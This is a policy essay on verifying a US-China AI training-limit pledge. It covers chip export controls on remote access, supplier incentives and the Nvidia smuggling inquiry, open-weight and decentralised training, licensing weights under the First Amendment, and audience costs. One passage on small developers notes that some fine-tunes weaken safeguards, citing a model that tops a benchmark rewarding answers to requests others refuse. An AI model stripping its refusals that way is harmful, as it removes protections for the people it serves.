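Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. It would require location checks on advanced chips before export, and exporters would have to tell the Commerce Department if they learned that a chip had been diverted. The bill had apparently not become law by early December 2026. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built location software, but customers could choose whether to install it, and smugglers presumably would not.

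### The American rule on remote access

For years a Chinese lab that could not buy an advanced American chip could legally rent one abroad. The Commerce Department decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that its export rules did not cover providing computing power over a network, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls the cloud "a path of least resistance" for companies that cannot buy the hardware.

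Congress began to close the gap on January 12, 2026, when the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give Commerce clear authority over cloud access, according to Latham & Watkins (2026). The think tank IAPS warned in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that the Senate's version defined cloud services too narrowly. The administration then acted without waiting for the bill. According to *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule in mid-November that took effect on November 19, and, unusually, the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it.

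#### Who needs a licence

The rule avoids the old interpretation by regulating the chip instead of the rental. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires exporters to get a licence if they know the chips are going to a data centre anywhere abroad that will give companies based in China a "significant volume of computing power". The same applies to companies whose ultimate parent is in China, and to those from Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo. If the data centre starts serving such customers only after it has the chips, its owner or operator needs the licence.

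Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. That many would need about a year to perform 10^25 operations and about a century to perform 10^27. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, which makes it harder to stay below the threshold by dividing a contract among several sites.

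The rule separately requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where Commerce sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt from this requirement if they file monthly reports, according to Stan (2026) in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*.

| Situation | Does the rule require a licence? |
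|---|---|
| An exporter ships chips to a data centre in Norway, knowing that it will rent 1,000 H100s to a Chinese lab | Yes |
| A data centre in Japan starts renting 2,000 H100s to a Chinese lab a year after buying them | Yes, and the owner or operator must get it |
| A data centre in Germany rents 500 H100s in total to Chinese companies | No, because this is below the threshold |
| A Malaysian company buys advanced chips for Malaysian customers | Yes, because of the destination |
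| A Chinese online shop rents chips in Japan to recommend products | No, because such systems are exempt |
| A Chinese lab rents 5,000 H100s in Texas | Apparently not, because nobody has exported the chips |
| An American lab exceeds 10^27 operations at its own site in Norway | No |

#### What a data centre must know

Data centres and exporters must carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including who owns them directly and indirectly. Under the export regulations, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer it when a company deliberately avoids the facts. A provider that never asks who owns a shell company could therefore still be found to have known. Data centres that were already above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence or stop the service. If they continue without one, they "face future export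 restrictions".

Washington had already extended its chip controls to cover a buyer's ownership as well as its location. On May 31, 2026, Commerce confirmed that a Chinese company's foreign subsidiaries also need licences to receive advanced chips, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains. The November rule applies the same principle to renting chips.

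The rule has a basic limitation as a tool for keeping an AI pledge, because it depends on a customer's nationality rather than on what the customer trains. Providers learn to investigate ownership by complying with it, which would be useful under any agreement. But the rule gives Washington no information about the largest American training runs, and it removed an earlier provision that controlled exports of model weights. Commerce could probably reuse the threshold, the method of counting linked sites and the ownership checks in a rule that covered every customer, but it would need a new statute to apply them to American labs at home.

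### When it pays to turn a customer away

A supplier has a financial reason to police its customers only if a bad sale would cost it more than it would earn. Let *g* be the profit on the sale, *p* the chance that the government catches and punishes the supplier, *F* the fine, and *L* the profit the supplier would lose if it also lost its export licences. A supplier that cares only about money refuses the sale when

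*p* × (*F* + *L*) > *g*

In August 2020 the United States tightened its restrictions on sales to Huawei. The hard-drive maker Seagate kept supplying Huawei after its two main competitors stopped, and sold it more than 7.4 million drives for about $1.1 billion. In April 2023 Seagate agreed to pay a $300 million penalty, which the Commerce Department described as more than twice its estimate of Seagate's profit on the sales. Seagate said it had believed it was complying with the law.

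The profit was therefore at most $150 million. Commerce also imposed a five-year export ban but suspended it, so *L* was close to zero unless Seagate offended again. The fine, *F*, was $300 million, which would deter a company in Seagate's position only if the chance of punishment was above 50 percent. Seagate could also pay in instalments over five years. At an annual discount rate of 8 percent, the fine was worth about $245 million, which raises the break-even chance to about 61 percent. Seagate had sold openly, so detection was likely, but a supplier that hid such a sale might well expect a lower chance of punishment.

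The law allowed a much larger fine, up to twice the value of the sales, or about $2.2 billion. At that size, a 7 percent chance of punishment would have been enough to deter the company. The same maximum deters a company with higher margins less. If a chipmaker keeps 60 cents of every dollar of sales as profit, the fine deters it only when the chance of punishment exceeds 30 percent.

Two features of the chip market change the result. When chips are scarce, a chipmaker that refuses a suspicious buyer can sell the same chips to someone else, so it loses very little profit. *L* also deters Nvidia, the most important supplier, less than the formula suggests. Losing its licences would be a disaster for Nvidia, but the American government wants Nvidia's chips in data centres around the world and would be reluctant to impose that penalty. A small distributor has more reason to fear losing its licences.

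The knowledge test also weakens the incentive, because *p* is the chance that the government finds the diverted chips and can prove that the supplier knew, or avoided knowing. A supplier that investigates thoroughly may create evidence against itself. Governments can correct this by punishing inadequate checks even when no chips are diverted.

Cloud providers have another conflict of interest. Google trains frontier models in its own data centres, Amazon has a large investment in Anthropic, and Alibaba both rents out compute and develops Qwen. As enforcers, these companies would have to report on themselves or on a company they partly own. An agreement would need someone else to check their records, perhaps by comparing them with the chipmaker's deliveries.

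### Nvidia, Megaspeed and the Senate

The American investigation of Nvidia concerns what the company knew about its customer Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American officials suspect of passing Nvidia chips to China. Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, reportedly helped arrange $12 billion in deals with Nvidia (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had an undisclosed relationship with her. American intelligence officials reportedly suspect her of ties to Chinese intelligence, but he disputes that she is a Chinese asset (PBS News, 2026, *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*). He resigned in November after the relationship became public, and Nvidia's board reinstated him later that month.

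Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) cites reports that the Commerce Department paused its investigation of Megaspeed after Nvidia's general counsel contacted officials. The department had also delayed for months adding Megaspeed to the Entity List, which names foreign firms that need a licence to receive controlled American goods. It added Megaspeed and six other South-East Asian entities on November 23, after the scandal broke. If the reports are accurate, a supplier's lawyer lowered the chance of punishment, *p* in the formula, by contacting officials.

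On December 3, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." It was the first time he had acknowledged smuggling to China, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He blamed a "very complicated" supply chain, while the committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, warned of a possible "cover-up" (The Straits Times, *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*, 2026). The committee's senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, asked why the government had let him put profits ahead of national security (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026).

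Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls and was strengthening its safeguards. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that he also disclosed that Trump had called him twice during his brief absence as chief executive. The congressional inquiry continues, and the Senate committee has authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick if he does not appear voluntarily on December 17.

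Two days before the hearing, House investigators had questioned Huang in private for more than 11 hours. The committees counted 138 answers of "I do not recall" and 122 of "I don't know", according to PBS News' *Nvidia CEO Huang said he did not know or could not recall* (2026). These counts are weak evidence of guilt, since witnesses under oath often answer this way on a lawyer's advice and the committees chose what to count. They more strongly suggest that investigators could not find out from Nvidia's chief executive where its chips had gone.

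Chips have been smuggled on a large scale. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to illegally export at least $160 million of advanced Nvidia chips. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China, according to a summary in AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). That much power would run very roughly a million H100s, more than enough for the 10^27-operation run in the earlier example.

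Huang's account is compatible with the evidence of smuggling. A chipmaker can obey the law as written while its products reach forbidden users through companies it has no proven reason to suspect. A rival state should therefore not treat a supplier's clean legal record as evidence that the supplier's government knows where the chips are.

### What banks' checks have achieved

Banks have had similar duties for decades. Under American anti-money-laundering law, they must identify customers, keep records, report suspicious transactions and sometimes refuse business. If delegated checks work well anywhere, it should be in banking, where firms face large fines and have long experience.

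The evidence on anti-money-laundering rules is discouraging. In *Anti-money laundering* (2020), Ronald Pol estimated that they affect less than 0.1 percent of criminal money, and that compliance costs are more than a hundred times the sums recovered. The estimate is rough, because nobody knows how much money criminals have, and it leaves out crimes that the rules deter. But Europol, the EU's police agency, found in 2017 that investigators followed up only about 10 percent of suspicious transaction reports.

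In a field experiment for *Global Shell Games* (2014), Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested identity checks by posing as consultants and emailing about 3,700 firms around the world that set up companies for clients. In nearly half of the replies, the firms did not ask for proper identification, and in 22 percent they did not ask for any. Firms in rich countries were more careless than those in tax havens. A cloud provider would have to find out who was behind such shell companies to learn who was renting its chips, though the firms in the experiment were not banks.

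Heavier fines can make reports less useful. In *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011), the economist Előd Takáts explains that a bank that fears a penalty for missing a criminal will report every doubtful transaction, and officials then cannot find the important reports among the rest. American financial firms filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 financial year.

Compute should be easier to police than money, at least for the largest training runs. A criminal can divide a million dollars into small deposits at many banks, but a lab that wants 10^27 operations in 90 days needs about 320,000 H100s or their equivalent. Few customers rent on that scale, so a government could read every report about them. This advantage would disappear if negotiators set the reporting threshold so low that it covered thousands of ordinary businesses.

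Banking law also offers a remedy for the knowledge problem, because prosecutors can punish a bank for poor controls without proving that its managers knew about each criminal customer. In October 2024 TD Bank pleaded guilty to failing to maintain an adequate anti-money-laundering programme and agreed to pay about $3 billion. It had left 92 percent of its transaction volume unmonitored for six years. American law also protects banks from lawsuits over the reports they file, and cloud providers would want the same protection before they reported a customer worth a billion dollars a year.

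### Enforcement inside another country

The United States can use suppliers to enforce limits in places where it has no inspectors. Its export rules cover many foreign-made chips because those chips depend on American designs, software or machinery, so it can restrict what TSMC makes in Taiwan and what a Singapore company does with the chips. Dutch and Japanese firms make much of the equipment for advanced chip factories, and their governments also restrict sales to China. Beijing cannot do the same to American labs because they hardly depend on Chinese compute.

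A limit on training would be easier to enforce if suppliers could cut off violators, but the United States holds most of this power. American suppliers could stop a Chinese lab from exceeding a limit, while China has no supplier that could do the same to an American lab. The arrangement therefore makes China's compliance less voluntary and gives Beijing no evidence about whether the United States will comply.

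Beijing also has good reasons to regard the controls as leverage. The November rule states that it will "undermine the ability" of companies from China and other listed countries to train advanced models, whether or not they respect any agreed limit. It took effect on the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. A year earlier, Washington had suspended another export rule for twelve months in return for China suspending its controls on rare earths, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025). Washington may value such controls, but its willingness to trade them away makes them a poor guarantee of anyone's safety.

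China has already objected to location checks. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected back doors in a chip designed for the Chinese market, citing American proposals to track chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. A Chinese official might still reasonably ask whether a chip that reports its position to an American company could one day be shut down remotely.

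Supporters of strict controls reply that the American lead in compute would make restraint possible. As Rhodium Group describes the argument, the United States can risk slowing its own labs only if China slows too. Rhodium estimates that with strict enforcement, the United States would have 12 times as much compute as Chinese firms in 2027, instead of 6. By 2030 the ratio could be from 5 to 17, depending on how quickly China expands its own chip production. The advantage could therefore be temporary, and each new restriction gives Beijing another reason to end it.

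The controls could support an agreement only if Washington tied them to China's conduct. The strategist Thomas Schelling observed in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that a threat works only when paired with an assurance that the threatened party will be safe if it complies. A promise to sell chips as long as Chinese labs stay below the ceiling, and to stop if one exceeds it, would give Beijing a reason to comply, which an unconditional cutoff does not.

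A balanced version would also give suppliers on both sides the same duties. American cloud providers would report American labs' largest runs, Chinese providers would report Chinese labs' largest runs, and each government would share the totals with the other. Alibaba and Huawei could do this as easily as Amazon and Google, and with similar conflicts of interest. Each side would still depend on the other's companies to report honestly, so inspectors would have to compare the reports with chip deliveries and electricity use. As Chinese labs move to Chinese chips, American suppliers will no longer be able to make that comparison for those labs, and only Beijing will be able to order Huawei to refuse a customer.

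## Developers that no government can vouch for

Chipmakers and cloud companies can tell a government about a customer who spends a billion dollars on a training run, but very little about people who download a finished model, pool chips over the internet, or alter a model on a few rented machines. A government lacks something different in each of these cases, though discussions of AI agreements often treat them as one.

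### Models that are already public

A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers it learns in training. Once a company has published them, a government usually knows which company did it and may be able to punish that company, but it cannot retrieve the copies, just as the State Department could not retrieve the pistol plans.

Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers, too, lose control of a model once they publish its weights. Khawam thinks export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. The June order against Anthropic worked only because the company had not published the weights.

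Open-weight models are close behind closed ones. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives longer gaps on tests of particular skills, with six to seven months for hacking ability in October and about seven months for a visual reasoning test in September. Open-weight models are probably even further behind the models that labs have not released.

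Open models can be dangerous even with a lag of half a year. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.ai, could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. If an agreement restrained only the labs that keep their weights private, open-weight developers might reach those labs' level within months.

Publishing a model's weights still doesn't give everyone its full power. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) note in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that running an open-weight model at scale takes specialised chips that most people cannot afford. A government can therefore act against someone who runs thousands of copies, but it can do much less about someone who needs only one, especially because small models improve quickly. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics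 card match the performance of frontier models within a year.

### Training spread over many places

Developers normally train a large model on thousands of chips in one building. Each group of chips holds a copy of the model, works through a different batch of text and calculates how to adjust the weights. The groups then average their adjustments to keep the copies identical, and start on the next batch. A large model has hundreds of billions of weights, so each exchange moves an enormous amount of data. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 this way over typical home connections would take about 5,000 years.

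Engineers have cut the traffic in two ways. One is to let the groups work alone for longer and average their results only occasionally. In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers let groups work through as many as 500 batches between exchanges and lost only a little quality. The other is to compress what the groups send by keeping only the largest adjustments and rounding them. However, the copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, and this gets worse as more groups take part. Epoch AI's rough extrapolation is that 10,000 participants would need about six times as much compute as a single data centre to get the same result.

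Kryś and colleagues use "distributed training" for a training run that one organisation coordinates across several sites, and "decentralised training" for one in which a community contributes the chips and nobody is in charge. No project was fully decentralised when they wrote.

When a company distributes a training run across several sites, the government knows whom to give orders to. Its only obstacle is that it may not know about the run, at least if the sites are small or the company hides their purpose. The largest projects would be hard to hide. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a ten-gigawatt network that could train a model with 100 times the compute of Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI.

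A government may also be unable to stop a decentralised training run, even if it has full legal power over the participants on its own territory. Participants may live in many countries, and when one drops out another can take over.

The best-documented large example is Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion weights. Participants trained it over ordinary internet connections on about 1.1 trillion tokens, or fragments of words (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, *Covenant-72B*, 2026). Anyone with the hardware could join without permission, and at least 70 participants contributed, about 17 at a time. In each round, they computed for 20 minutes and then exchanged results for about 70 seconds, so the slow connections wasted little time. Each participant needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 data-centre chips, which are much easier to trace than gaming computers.

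Covenant-72B scored about as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023. Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, thought Covenant-72B would have pleased users in 2023 or 2024 but was a bit old-fashioned for 2026. Cruz, in *Orion-100B*, reports on a later project that trained a model with 100 billion weights at about 65 percent of the speed of an equivalent data centre, though this was an early run and the report comes from the developer.

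Open projects can also use a conventional data centre. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) announced a training run on compute donated by the foundation of Nvidia's chief executive and his wife. Marin began at Stanford University and publishes its code, data and results as it goes. Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026) puts the planned compute at about 2.7 × 10^24 operations.

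| Model | Developer and setting | Training operations |
|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | Prime Intellect, over the internet | 6 × 10^22 |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | Covenant AI, over the internet | About 4.8 × 10^23 |
| Marin 535B (2026) | Open project with donated chips | 2.7 × 10^24 (planned) |
| Kimi K2.5 (2026) | Moonshot, open weights | 5.8 × 10^24 |
| GPT-5 (2025) | OpenAI, closed weights | 6.6 × 10^25 |
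| Grok 4 (2025) | xAI, closed weights | 5 × 10^26 |

Epoch AI estimated the figures for the three company models and calls those for GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative. Covenant-72B used about a thousandth of Grok 4's compute, and frontier training runs have probably grown since.

Decentralised training runs have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with about fivefold for frontier runs. Epoch AI still doubts that they will catch up this decade, mainly because the networks will struggle to gather enough chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) takes seriously the possibility that governments could lose the ability to detect frontier runs within a decade if distributed training keeps scaling.

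*Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, assumes that decentralised training will work with minimal losses. They made this pessimistic assumption deliberately, so that their proposals would still work if it came true. It means that inspections would have to cover small data centres as well as large ones. Even so, they think states could verify rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. The assumption is too pessimistic for 2026, when the largest documented training run over the internet is a thousand times smaller than Grok 4's, but it seems prudent for a treaty meant to last ten years.

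Planning for the worst case would require governments to watch far more sites. Harack and colleagues note that exempting weaker chips would make an agreement much easier to implement but leave a good deal of AI work outside it. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) recommends looking for hidden training runs by tracking chips, encouraging whistleblowers and examining companies' accounts.

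### Small developers who alter existing models

Altering a model takes far less compute than training one. Covenant AI trained a model, then turned it into a chatbot using about 1 percent as much compute. A cloud provider that watches for billion-dollar customers would not notice a job of that size.

Most alterations to a model are harmless, such as adapting it to a language or a profession, but some weaken its safeguards. Nous Research's *Introducing Hermes 4.3* advertises a model with 36 billion weights, trained over a decentralised network, that came top in RefusalBench, a test in which models score higher for answering requests that others refuse. Prime Intellect, an American start-up, altered an Alibaba model using more than 800 machines in a decentralised network. It would be hard to say whether an American or a Chinese pledge covered the result.

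Governments mainly lack knowledge of what these developers do. They could find and prosecute any one of them, but they cannot know what thousands of people do on private machines. The US government also lacks clear legal power, because no federal statute covers such alterations. Governments may also lack the will to act, since few politicians want to police students and small firms.

### Could Washington require a licence to publish weights?

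A government has its best chance of controlling an open-weight model before the developer publishes it. According to Masnick's *ai safety*, the Trump administration considered banning or limiting such models in July 2026. Nvidia organised an open letter against the idea. OpenAI and Google signed it a few days late, and Anthropic did not sign.

A licensing law could violate the First Amendment. American courts presume that a prior restraint, a rule requiring official permission before publication, is unconstitutional. That presumption applies only if model weights are speech, and Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether they are in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*. According to Zvi's *The Once And Future Fable #5*, former Trump adviser Dean Ball thinks the most important legal questions in AI all concern the First Amendment.

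*AI + 1A* (Barthold, 2026) argues that the Constitution protects what AI models produce, because Americans have a right to receive ideas whatever their source and because AI companies exercise editorial control when they choose training data, objectives and guardrails. Barthold relies partly on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a Supreme Court case about social media. A lawyer could cite older cases about computer code to argue that the Constitution also protects model weights. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), an appeals panel held that the government could not require a mathematician to get an export licence before publishing an encryption program. The court later withdrew that opinion for a rehearing that never took place. Another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code.

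However, programmers read and discuss source code, whereas nobody can read billions of weights. People publish weights mostly for what a computer can do with them. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a third appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because Congress had targeted what the program did, not what it expressed. Hyperdimensional's *Is AI in Trouble at the Supreme Court?* also doubts that the First Amendment will stop burdensome AI regulation, citing remarks in *Moody* in which justices questioned whether AI is simply an extension of its user's will. Those remarks did not settle the question, because the Supreme Court sent the case back for more facts.

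Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, concludes that the court's rulings leave the federal government limited room to regulate open-weight AI. Vagle recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system, whether or not courts decide that weights are speech. The classic protections come from *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), which requires a film censor to decide quickly, go to court to enforce a refusal, and prove there that the film is unprotected. Licensing AI models with similar protections would probably require a statute that names specific dangers, a published standard for judging them, and a short deadline for decisions. The June order against Anthropic, which officials did not base on formal testing, would be a poor precedent.

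Courts have occasionally accepted prior restraints. In 1979 a federal judge, persuaded of the danger, stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case six months later, after others had published similar information and made the order useless.

A treaty would not free the US government from these limits, because the Supreme Court made clear in *Reid v. Covert* (1957) that an international agreement cannot override constitutional rights. The government could more safely promise to limit the size of training runs. Such a rule would regulate the use of computers regardless of what the resulting model can express, although a lab might still argue that it restricts speech, as rationing a newspaper's ink would.

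### What China could do

Beijing has no comparable obstacle. It could tell a handful of labs to stop publishing weights, make approval part of model registration, and order Chinese hosting sites to remove files. It already blocks Hugging Face, the main foreign hosting site. Washington would struggle to stop Americans from downloading Chinese models. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that required people to request communist propaganda from abroad in writing before they could receive it.

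The Chinese government has mostly lacked the will to restrict open weights, and state policy still supports their release. That may change, and some companies have become more cautious on their own. Alibaba has published many of its Qwen models, but Epoch AI lists Qwen 3.6 Plus as available only through online access. If Beijing promised to prevent the release of dangerous weights and a large Chinese lab published them anyway, a rival would have good reason to suspect that Beijing had chosen to break its promise. An American failure could more plausibly be involuntary, at least if a court had blocked the government's attempt to prevent the release.

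Once the weights are public, the difference between the two systems matters much less. Neither government can restore the limit that the developer broke, because it can't recall copies from other countries or even find them all at home. Both can still prosecute misuse, stop companies from selling access to the model, restrict the supply of chips to people who want to run it on a large scale, and warn the owners of vulnerable computer systems.

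### Is an agreement worthless if anyone can break it?

A sceptic could argue that if volunteers, or a company in a third country, can build the forbidden model anyway, it makes no sense for Washington and Beijing to restrain their labs, because the labs that obeyed would only lose their lead.

Governments have agreed to ban other weapons without being able to vouch for every group that might make them. In 1995 Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, made sarin and killed 13 people on the Tokyo underground. The Chemical Weapons Convention still came into force two years later, and its members have since destroyed more than 70,000 tonnes of chemical agents. The risk that a small group might make nerve gas in secret is no reason for governments to keep stockpiles. The comparison is imperfect because a small group's AI model, unlike a batch of sarin, can spread to millions of computers.

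Supporters of an agreement can reply that it need cover only activity large enough to matter. Covenant-72B would have needed about 2,000 times as much compute to reach the ceiling of 10^27 operations used in earlier examples. Epoch AI estimates that a network with the peak power of Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could perform about 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days, a fiftieth of the ceiling. A network with as much equipment as Bitcoin's, worth about $30 billion, could perform 3 × 10^27. Unpaid volunteers therefore probably couldn't exceed the ceiling, but a network that paid its participants might, and the network that trained Covenant-72B already rewarded participants through a blockchain.

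### How long a threshold lasts

Rahman lists several different thresholds for training compute: the European Union's 10^25 operations, California's 10^26, and a proposed treaty's ban on training above 10^24 and alterations above 10^23. Compute is only a rough measure of what a model can do. The original March 2023 version of GPT-4 used about 2.1 × 10^25 operations and scored 126 on Epoch AI's capability index. DeepSeek-V3.2, from December 2025, scored 146 with a fifth of the compute.

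Suppose two governments set a ceiling of 10^27 because they consider models above it too dangerous. Call the ceiling *C*, and call the largest run that can escape their oversight *S*. Training becomes *e* times as efficient each year, and the runs that escape oversight grow by a factor of *g*. After *t* years, such a run can match the capability that the ceiling was meant to prevent, where

*S* × (*e* × *g*)^*t* = *C*

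Let *S* be the training compute of Covenant-72B, 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, and let *e* be the factor by which training efficiency improves each year. Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months, so *e* is about 2.8.

| Yearly growth of runs outside oversight | Years until one matches the ceiling's capability |
|---|---|
| None | 7.4 |
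| Twofold | 4.4 |
| Fivefold | 2.9 |
| Twentyfold, the trend since 2020 | 1.9 |

In the last row, the ceiling fails in under two years, even though decentralised runs are still far smaller than frontier ones. Those runs only have to reach the ceiling, which is fixed and gets easier to reach every year.

The calculation is probably too pessimistic about volunteers. Covenant-72B came out almost three years after Llama 2 70B and needed a little over half as much compute to reach similar scores. If the compute required had fallen by a factor of 2.8 each year, Covenant-72B would have needed only about a sixteenth as much as Llama 2 70B. Frontier labs don't publish all their methods, and slow connections make volunteers' training somewhat less efficient.

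Well-funded companies can move faster than the formula allows. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored within two points of GPT-5 less than six months after GPT-5's release, with about an eleventh of the compute. Moonshot may have had help from other companies' models, since Anthropic has accused it of harvesting Claude's answers. An agreement that counts only training operations would not cover that shortcut.

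The governments could lower the ceiling by a factor of 2.8 every year to keep pace. After six years it would be about 2 × 10^24, below the planned compute of Marin 535B, a research project running on donated chips. An agreement between two great powers about a few frontier labs would then ban a project like that. Officials would also have to watch many more developers, most of them harmless.

Washington and Beijing could still make a credible promise if they kept it narrow. They could guarantee a result for the largest training runs over perhaps three years, review the ceiling every year, and promise only their best efforts against everyone else. A longer guarantee would depend on how fast other developers learn to train models cheaply, which neither government controls.

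## Whether openness or control makes a pledge more believable

Suppose the United States and China both promised to keep their largest training runs below a ceiling for three years. Each could claim that its political system made its word more reliable. The American argument relies on openness:

1. Courts, reporters, legislators and company insiders expose violations.
2. Voters and political opponents punish leaders who break public promises.
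3. Leaders expect this punishment, so they keep their promises.
4. A rival can see from abroad that all this happens.

The Chinese argument relies on control:

1. The leadership can order companies to comply without asking a legislature or a court.
2. The companies obey.
3. No election brings in a successor who cancels the promise.
4. The leadership wants to keep the promise.

The argument that state control of AI labs makes a pledge more believable works only if the government wants to comply, because a government that controls its labs can also use them to cheat. People who make this argument tend to leave that condition out.

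### Do leaders pay for breaking their word?

The argument from openness depends on audience costs, the political damage leaders suffer at home for breaking a public commitment. *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon 1994) models these costs in a military crisis between two states. At each moment, either leader can attack, back down or escalate, and backing down does more damage at home the longer the confrontation lasts. A bluffing leader has reason to back down early, so each side learns about the other from how long it stays in. Fearon concluded that the side with the stronger domestic audience, such as a democracy, is less likely to back down, and that democracies should be able to signal their intentions more credibly.

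The audience-cost model is about threats, and everyone can see a leader back down from a public threat. But a lab can exceed a training limit without anyone outside noticing, so the audience cost of breaking an AI pledge depends on how likely the audience is to find out.

Jessica Weeks argued in *Autocratic Audience Costs* (2008) that dictators can face audience costs too. The Soviet leadership removed Nikita Khrushchev in 1964, and Argentina's junta replaced several of its own presidents. Weeks expected audience costs wherever insiders can organise against a leader who does not control the secret police and all appointments, as long as foreigners can see that insiders have this ability. She tested this by measuring how often the targets of threats or attacks responded with military action in disputes from 1946 to 1999. A low rate suggests that targets took the challenger seriously.

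| Challenger | Estimated chance that the target responded militarily |
|---|---|
| Stable democracy | About 27% |
| Single-party state | About 27% |
| Military regime | About 37% |
| New democracy | 44% |
| Personal dictatorship | 48% |

Weeks found that single-party states did as well as democracies. But China has moved towards personal rule since Xi abolished the presidential term limit in 2018 and purged many of his senior generals. If Weeks is right, the concentration of power that makes Chinese companies more obedient also leaves fewer people who could punish Xi for breaking a pledge.

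Other scholars doubt that audience costs matter much anywhere. In *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility* (2012), Alexander Downes and Todd Sechser pointed out that many of the disputes in such data include no explicit threat. When they looked only at demands backed by threats, democracies were no more successful than other states. *The Cost of Empty Threats* (2011), by Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard, examined crises since 1945 and found hardly any in which audience costs had worked as the theory predicts. Leaders avoided threats that would commit them, and the public cared more about the policy than about whether the leader had been consistent. Snyder and Borghard also found that authoritarian governments did not see democratic audience costs as the theorists do, which gives reason to doubt that Beijing would find those costs reassuring.

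Partisanship weakens the punishment further. Before the 2024 election, Myrick asked 4,000 Americans to imagine either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump responding to a foreign crisis (*Five Questions on Polarization and International Politics*, 2026). People tended to approve of a response when their own party's president made it and disapprove of the same response when the other party's did. A president who broke an AI pledge might therefore lose few supporters. If the pledge were as vague as "minimum guardrails", voters could not tell whether the president had broken it.

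Voters may also know too little to punish anyone. Xinyuan Dai argued in *The Conditional Nature of Democratic Compliance* (2006) that whether a democracy complies depends on which domestic groups have electoral influence and can tell what the government is doing. In AI, the labs are far better informed than the voters who might want limits on them.

### The record of alliances

Most statistical research on whether democracies keep their promises concerns military alliances. Theoretical work on the question includes Charles Lipson's *Reliable Partners* (2003). Its chapter *Why Democratic Bargains Are Reliable* argues that constitutional procedures make a commitment harder to undo, open debate lets foreigners judge how much support it has, and voters can remove leaders who damage the country's reputation. Lipson used this theory to explain peace among democracies, so it fits a bargain between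 two democracies better than one between the United States and China.

Leeds, Mattes and Vogel (2009), in *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments*, tested whether states become less reliable allies when a new leader draws support from different groups in society than the previous one, which frequent elections could make common in democracies. In two-country alliances between 1919 and 2001, such changes made non-democracies more likely to end an alliance early but had no effect in democracies. This is good evidence against the claim that authoritarian promises last longer, at least once the leader changes. Xi has led China since 2012 and may stay for years, so this weakness might not show during a three-year pledge.

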